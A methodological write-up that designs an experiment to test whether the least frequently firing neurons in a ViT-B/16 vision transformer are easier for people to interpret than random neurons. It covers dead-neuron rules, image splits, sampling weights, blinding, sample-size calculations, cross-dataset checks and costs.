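Human experiments have not settled whether rarely firing neurons are easier to understand, so firing frequency is a natural statistic to test first. The design below tests whether the 10% of neurons in ViT-B/16 that fire most rarely are easier to understand than random ones. The exact numbers are examples, and others could be equally reasonable if the researchers choose them in advance.

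### The claim and the population

The claim has to specify the model, the neurons, the statistic and the score. The claim here is that, in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the 10% of live neurons that fire least often score higher on average in a forced-choice test than randomly chosen live neurons.

This model computes its output from only the class token, so the patch activations in its last block cannot affect the output. For this reason, when Oikarinen and colleagues studied 100 random neurons from that block, they used only the activations at the class token. Doing the same in a study of all blocks would give neurons in the last block one activation per image and the rest 196. It is simpler to leave out the last block and limit the claim to the other eleven, which contain 11 × 3,072 = 33,792 neurons.

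The researchers should write down all their choices before anyone scores a neuron. With three token reductions, two dead-neuron rules and two kinds of control set, they could run twelve analyses. If there were no real difference and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 1% level would be $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or 11%. Analyses of the same neurons are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but still above 1%.

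### Firing frequency and dead neurons

GELU has no exact off state, so this study counts a neuron as firing on a patch when its activation is positive. Li, You and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* by training a ViT-B/16 with ReLU instead. Accuracy on ImageNet-21k fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%, and an average of 6.3% of the activations in the model's feed-forward layers were nonzero.

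A typical neuron fires on about 12 of the 196 patches in an image, so counting the images in which a neuron fires, instead of the patches, would hide most of the differences between neurons. If patches were independent, a neuron that fires on 1% of them would fire somewhere in 86% of images, and one that fires on 6.3% would fire in practically all. Active patches cluster in real images, which weakens the effect, but the share of patches is still more informative. To rank images, the study uses the maximum activation over patches, because the mean can hide a strong response on a single patch. Both measures exclude the class token.

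Dead neurons are especially likely to distort a comparison that selects neurons for low firing frequency, because they never fire. Suppose that 2% of the population is dead and scores 0.55, while all other neurons score 0.80. Without a rule to exclude them, dead neurons would make up a fifth of the tenth that fires least often and lower its average to 0.75, while a random set would average 0.795. Rare firing would seem to make neurons harder to understand, even though the live neurons in both sets score the same.

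The study therefore removes dead neurons from the whole population before it draws either set. A neuron counts as live if it meets two conditions:

- It fires on at least 20 of the 100,000 images used for selection.
- The standard deviation of its activations, multiplied by the length of its output vector, is at least 1% of the median for its block.

The first condition removes neurons that never fire or fire too rarely to study. The second removes neurons that are always on at nearly the same level, and it does not depend on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activations.

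There may be few dead neurons to remove. Li and colleagues found that every neuron in one layer of T5, a language model, fired on at least one of 409,600 tokens. About 93.5% fired on less than 10% of tokens, and 99% fired on more than 1%. If ViT-B/16 is similar, most of its neurons fire fairly rarely, so the tenth that fire least often may not differ much from a typical neuron.

### Three groups of images

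The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, which the researchers split at random into three groups:

| Group | Images | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | Measure firing frequency, remove dead neurons and select the rarest tenth |
| B | 590,000 | Provide the example images that explain each neuron |
| C | 590,000 | Provide the query images on which people are tested |

Group A can be small because firing frequency is easy to estimate. Even in the least favourable case, where a neuron fires on every patch of 1% of images and nowhere else, the standard error of its estimated frequency is only 0.03 percentage points. The other two groups must be large enough to contain rare features. A feature that occurs in 20 images of group A should occur in about 118 images in each of the other groups.

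For each neuron, the researchers take the 90 top-activating images from group B and divide them into ten sets of nine. They can use Zimmermann and colleagues' method of splitting the ranking into nine bands and drawing one image from each band for every set, so that all the sets activate the neuron about equally strongly. They use the ten top-activating images from group C as the high query images and pair each with a random image from the lower half of that group's ranking. Participants see no low-activation examples, so they cannot succeed by matching the low query image to them.

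Keeping group C separate prevents chance patterns in the selection or example images from raising the scores. Separating A from B keeps chance patterns in the selection images from also affecting the examples. For instance, a neuron may appear to fire rarely because its feature happens to be scarce in group A. If its examples also came from group A, they would be poor and would lower the selected set's score. With 100,000 images, this effect is small for firing frequency but could be large for the maximum or kurtosis.

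A random split does not fully separate the groups if the collection contains near-identical photographs. Copies of one zebra picture could end up in all three groups, and participants would then only have to recognise the picture. The researchers should find near-duplicates before splitting the collection and assign all copies of a picture to the same group.

### Drawing neurons and using sampling weights

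If all the neurons are live, the rarest tenth contains about 3,380. The researchers randomly draw 340 of these for the selected set and another 340 from the whole live population for the random control set. They should not take the 340 rarest neurons, because that would test a claim about the rarest hundredth of the population rather than the rarest tenth.

Using several control sets shows how much the result depends on which neurons are drawn. Following Dravid and colleagues, researchers can split each set of 340 into five groups of 68 and compare the groups in pairs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, each of the five differences has a standard error of $0.15\sqrt{2/68}$, or 2.6 points. If the true difference is 5 points, the five results will typically range from about 2 to 8. If automated scores exist for every neuron, researchers can instead draw thousands of random control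 sets and count how often one scores at least as high as the selected set.

Each live neuron should have the same chance of entering the control set. A study that draws a layer first needs a correction, because it favours neurons in narrow layers. In the earlier example of a convolutional network with 100 units averaging 0.9 in one layer and 900 averaging 0.8 in another, the probability of drawing a given unit is

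$$p = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.005 \quad \text{or} \quad p = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{900} \approx 0.00056 .$$

To correct for this, the researchers give each sampled unit a weight of $1/p$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i s_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i} .$$

Units from the wide layer then count nine times as much as units from the narrow one. If the sample contains 42 units from each layer, the unweighted average is 0.85 and the weighted average is

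$$\frac{42 \times 1 \times 0.9 + 42 \times 9 \times 0.8}{42 \times 1 + 42 \times 9} = 0.81,$$

which is the average over all 1,000 units.

The correction reduces precision because a few units receive most of the total weight. If scores vary equally in both layers, a weighted sample is about as precise as a uniform sample of $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ units. In this example, that is 51 units instead of 84.

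Every block in ViT-B/16 has 3,072 hidden neurons, so a study that draws from all of them does not need to weight the blocks, but removing dead neurons can leave the blocks with different numbers of neurons. The easiest way to avoid this problem is to draw from a single list of the live neurons in all blocks.

Images also need weights when raters see more highly activating ones than a random draw would contain. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows this oversampling as long as researchers correct the result. Suppose raters see 50 images from the 1% that activate a neuron most and 50 from the remaining 99%, and find the described feature in 40 of the first group and one of the second. The feature appears in 41% of the images shown, but the estimate for the whole collection is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.8%. The forced-choice test needs no such correction because its result isn't meant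 to describe typical images.

### When to match the control set

Rarely firing neurons are probably not spread evenly over the network. Li and colleagues found that activations were sparser in the middle layers than in the first and last few, so the tenth of neurons that fire least often may come mostly from the middle layers. If neurons there are harder to understand for some other reason, comparing them with a random set would mix the effect of rare firing with the effect of layer.

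In this invented example, the network has middle and outer blocks of equal size, and rare neurons score 5 points higher than other neurons in both.

| Blocks | Share of population | Share of selected set | Score of rare neurons | Score of other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Outer | 50% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The selected set averages 0.820 and the population 0.805, so an unmatched control set gives a difference of 1.5 points. A control set with the same 80:20 mix of blocks would average 0.777, which gives a difference of 4.3 points. This difference is smaller than the full 5 points because some of the control neurons also fire rarely.

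The unmatched difference of 1.5 points is the practical gain from using the rule. The matched difference of 4.3 points measures how rare firing relates to the score within a layer, which matters to anyone who believes rare firing itself goes with clarity. It would also show that the rule could be improved by taking the rarest tenth of neurons in each layer instead of overall.

One random set can provide both numbers. For the matched comparison, the researchers weight each control neuron by its block's share of the selected set divided by that block's share of the control set. In the example, the weights are 1.6 for middle blocks and 0.4 for outer ones, which makes the 340 control neurons about as informative as 250 unweighted ones.

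There is less reason to match on activation size. The forced-choice test uses only the ranking of images, which stays the same if all of a neuron's activations double. Size matters more in removal experiments, because removing a larger activation can do more damage. Matching on mean activation would distort this study, because it could pair neurons that fire rarely but strongly with neurons that fire often but weakly. For example, a neuron that fires on 1% of patches at a strength of 2 has a mean of about 0.02, and so does one that fires on 10% of patches at a strength of 0.2.

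Matching control neurons to the selected ones on firing frequency would remove the effect the study is meant to measure. The controls would have to fire as rarely as the selected neurons, so they would come from the same tenth of the population, and the expected difference in clarity would be zero whether or not rare firing is related to clarity. Matching is valuable when neurons are selected by a different rule. For example, comparing Rosetta neurons with random neurons that fire equally often would show whether having a counterpart in another model helps predict clarity beyond what rare firing already predicts.

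### Hiding the sets from the judges

The researchers shuffle the 680 neurons and give them codes that do not reveal which set each neuron belongs to. Each participant answers 40 trials, 20 from each set, so differences in skill or attention between participants affect both sets equally. No participant sees the same neuron twice. The same rules apply to an automated judge, which should receive the same prompt and the same number of images for every neuron.

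Test items can reveal the answer even when the labels are hidden. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports an example from tests of 500 learned features of the language model GPT-2 small. The scorer had to decide whether marked words in a text fitted an explanation. In most texts that activated the feature, the strongest activation was on the central word. A rule that answered yes whenever the central word was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 without using the explanation, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read it. The stored tests did not record which words were marked, so the 0.979 figure depends on reconstructing the marks from the software's code.

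A visual test could have a similar flaw. If the top images of rarely firing neurons tend to show one large, striking object, participants could do well by choosing the more striking of the two query images. Researchers can check for this by repeating some trials with the example images of a different neuron from the same set. If people then scored 0.60 on the selected set and 0.53 on the random set, the query images alone could account for up to 7 points of any difference. Ideally, scores would fall to near chance with the wrong examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports a similar drop on texts without the positional clue, where the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

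A claim about what the model has learned would also need an untrained network as a baseline, because shuffled examples do not show how interpretable an untrained network's neurons would seem.

### How many neurons and how many answers

Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference the study should detect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of scores between neurons. For a comparison of two averages, each set needs about

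$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{\delta^2}$$

neurons. A two-sided test at the 1% level has $z_{\text{significance}} = 2.576$, and 95% power has $z_{\text{power}} = 1.645$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.10$, this gives 80 neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues planned to use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and does not assume normally distributed scores. It needs about 5% more neurons if the scores are in fact normal, and with a small-sample correction the number comes to the 86 they calculated.

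Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample size. The table includes the 5% increase for the rank test but not the small-sample correction, which would raise its first entry from 84 to 86.

| Difference to detect | 1% significance, 95% power | 5% significance, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84 | 37 |
| 5 points | about 335 | 148 |
| 3 points | 933 | 411 |
| 2 points | 2,099 | 925 |

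This study is designed to detect a difference of 5 points between the sets, the expected gain from selecting the top tenth if the correlation between firing frequency and the score has a magnitude of about 0.2. Each set has 340 neurons because that number divides evenly into five groups and, with 30 answers per neuron, requires exactly 510 participants. The 95% confidence interval will then extend about 2.3 points on either side of the estimated difference, so a result near zero would be evidence against a 5-point difference.

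The spread between neurons depends on the score, so the researchers should run a pilot first. The figure of 0.15 comes from convolutional networks and a test that also showed low-activation examples. Other scores can vary more. Oikarinen and colleagues used human ratings to estimate how well explanations matched the activations of their 100 ViT-B/16 neurons. The best method averaged a correlation of 0.24 with a standard error of 0.022, which implies a standard deviation of 0.22 between neurons. With that spread, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 720 neurons per set.

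More answers per neuron cannot replace more neurons. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.13 and each neuron receives $m$ answers, the variance of a set's average is roughly

$$\frac{0.13^2}{n} + \frac{0.16}{nm},$$

where 0.16 is the variance of a single answer when 80% are correct. The second term depends only on the total number of answers, while the first falls only if the study includes more neurons. The table shows three designs that give about the same precision.

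| Answers per neuron | Neurons per set | Total answers per set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1,070 | about 3,200 |
| 30 | 340 | 10,200 |
| 300 | about 270 | about 80,000 |

Collecting 300 answers per neuron instead of 30 would reduce the number of neurons needed in each set by only about 70. Collecting three per neuron would take much less work if only the average mattered, but three answers give little information about any single neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 to keep the error in each unit's score below about 0.1, which also lets others use the scores to study individual neurons.

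The analysis has to treat the neuron as the unit. If the researchers treated the 10,200 answers in each set as independent, the standard error of the difference would appear to be 0.6 points instead of the correct 1.1, and many chance differences would look significant.

### A second collection of images

Held-out images come from the same collection as the examples, so they cannot show whether an explanation holds elsewhere. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in a language model can appear to respond to very different things in different collections. From each of four text collections, they took the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical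 events, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

Each list suggested a clear meaning, but the meanings were unrelated. Two annotators looked at lists for 25 randomly chosen neurons, mixed with lists of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and in 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

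Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for this. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT represents similar sentences by similar vectors. The sentences with the most extreme activations in one collection therefore often resemble each other, whatever the neuron responds to in general. People also tend to see patterns that aren't there. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output, not hidden feed-forward neurons, and random directions produced the illusion just as often. The result therefore does not show how common the problem is among neurons in a vision transformer.

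Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, automatically labelled 123 neurons of a ResNet18, a convolutional network, using two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the labels from the two collections were very different. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the collections, because a method can only choose labels that a collection contains. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

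Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images similar to those the model was trained on, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend several datasets. The study can follow both recommendations by using ImageNet for the main comparison and a different collection, such as photographs of places, for a second test. In the second test, participants see the same ImageNet examples, but the query images come from the other collection. Suppose a neuron responds to stripes, and its ImageNet examples all show zebras. People who conclude that it detects zebras will do well on ImageNet but may fail when the query image shows a pedestrian crossing.

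The second collection might contain no images that activate a neuron strongly. A neuron that responds to zebras, for example, would then seem to fail only because the collection has no zebras. This problem would affect rarely firing neurons most. The study should therefore use a high query image only if it activates the neuron at least as strongly as the weakest of that neuron's 90 ImageNet examples. It should also report how many neurons in each set have enough such images.

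Firing frequency can also change between collections. The researchers should recompute it and report what share of the selected neurons would still be in the tenth that fires least often. A share close to 10% would mean the rule had selected for a property of ImageNet more than of the neurons.

### The procedure and what to report

In outline, the main experiment is:

```
live = neurons in blocks 1-11 that pass both dead-neuron conditions on A
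rare = tenth of live with the smallest share of positive patches on A
S    = 340 random neurons from rare
R    = 340 random neurons from live

for each neuron u in S and R, in random order:
    examples = 90 top images in B, ranked by maximum over patches
    high     = 10 top images in C, ranked in the same way
    low      = 10 random images from the lower half of C
    score[u] = share correct among 30 answers

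unmatched = mean(score in S) - mean(score in R)
weight[u] = (block's share of S) / (block's share of R), for u in R
matched   = mean(score in S) - weighted mean(score in R)
```

A reader needs the following information to judge the result or compare it with another study.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Population | Model and training data, blocks included, number of neurons |
| Activation | Token reduction, treatment of the class token, firing threshold |
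| Exclusions | Dead-neuron rule and the number removed from each block |
| Selection | Statistic, cut-off, and how the tested neurons were drawn from those that qualified |
| Images | Source and size of each group, treatment of duplicates |
| Control set | Population, any matching, sampling weights, number of separate draws |
| Judging | Instructions, number of judges and answers, what judges knew, rejected answers |
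| Scores | Mean and standard deviation of each set, with the full distributions |
| Difference | Unmatched and matched estimates with confidence intervals, and the result for each group |
| Checks | Scores with shuffled examples and with the second image collection |

### Cost and simpler designs

Zimmermann and colleagues report that recording a model's activations on the ImageNet training images takes no more than about four hours on a single graphics card. They spent about 12,000 dollars on participants for 76,000 usable answers, or 16 cents per answer including fees and rejected work. At that price, the main experiment's 20,400 answers would cost about 3,200 dollars. Repeating the whole test with a second collection would double the cost, and a shuffled-example check on 68 neurons per set would add about 650 dollars.

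If only the average matters, using three answers per neuron and about 1,070 neurons per set reduces the cost of the main experiment to about 1,000 dollars. The rating method of Oikarinen and colleagues costs even less per neuron, at 72 cents for each explanation, but it suits this question poorly because its correlation score can be higher for neurons that rarely fire, even when people understand them no better.

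A smaller study with 84 neurons per set, one image collection and no matching would cost about 800 dollars and could detect a difference of 10 points. It would add little to the existing evidence on firing frequency. For the top tenth of neurons by firing frequency to score 10 points higher, frequency would need a correlation of about 0.38 with the score. A correlation that large would have had a 95% chance of being significant among the 84 ViT-B units that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. Reanalysing their released data would be a better first step, and it is free. For kurtosis or variance, which nobody has tested in this way, the small study would be worth running before a larger one.

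Narrower claims do not need every part of the full design. A researcher who wants only a practical selection rule can skip the matched comparison, and one who wants to show that a clear neuron exists needs only fresh images and enough answers for that neuron, with no control set. But any claim that selected neurons are clearer than random ones needs a random control set, the same dead-neuron rule for both sets, and query images that were not used for selection. These requirements add little cost, because the main expense is paying people to judge the images.
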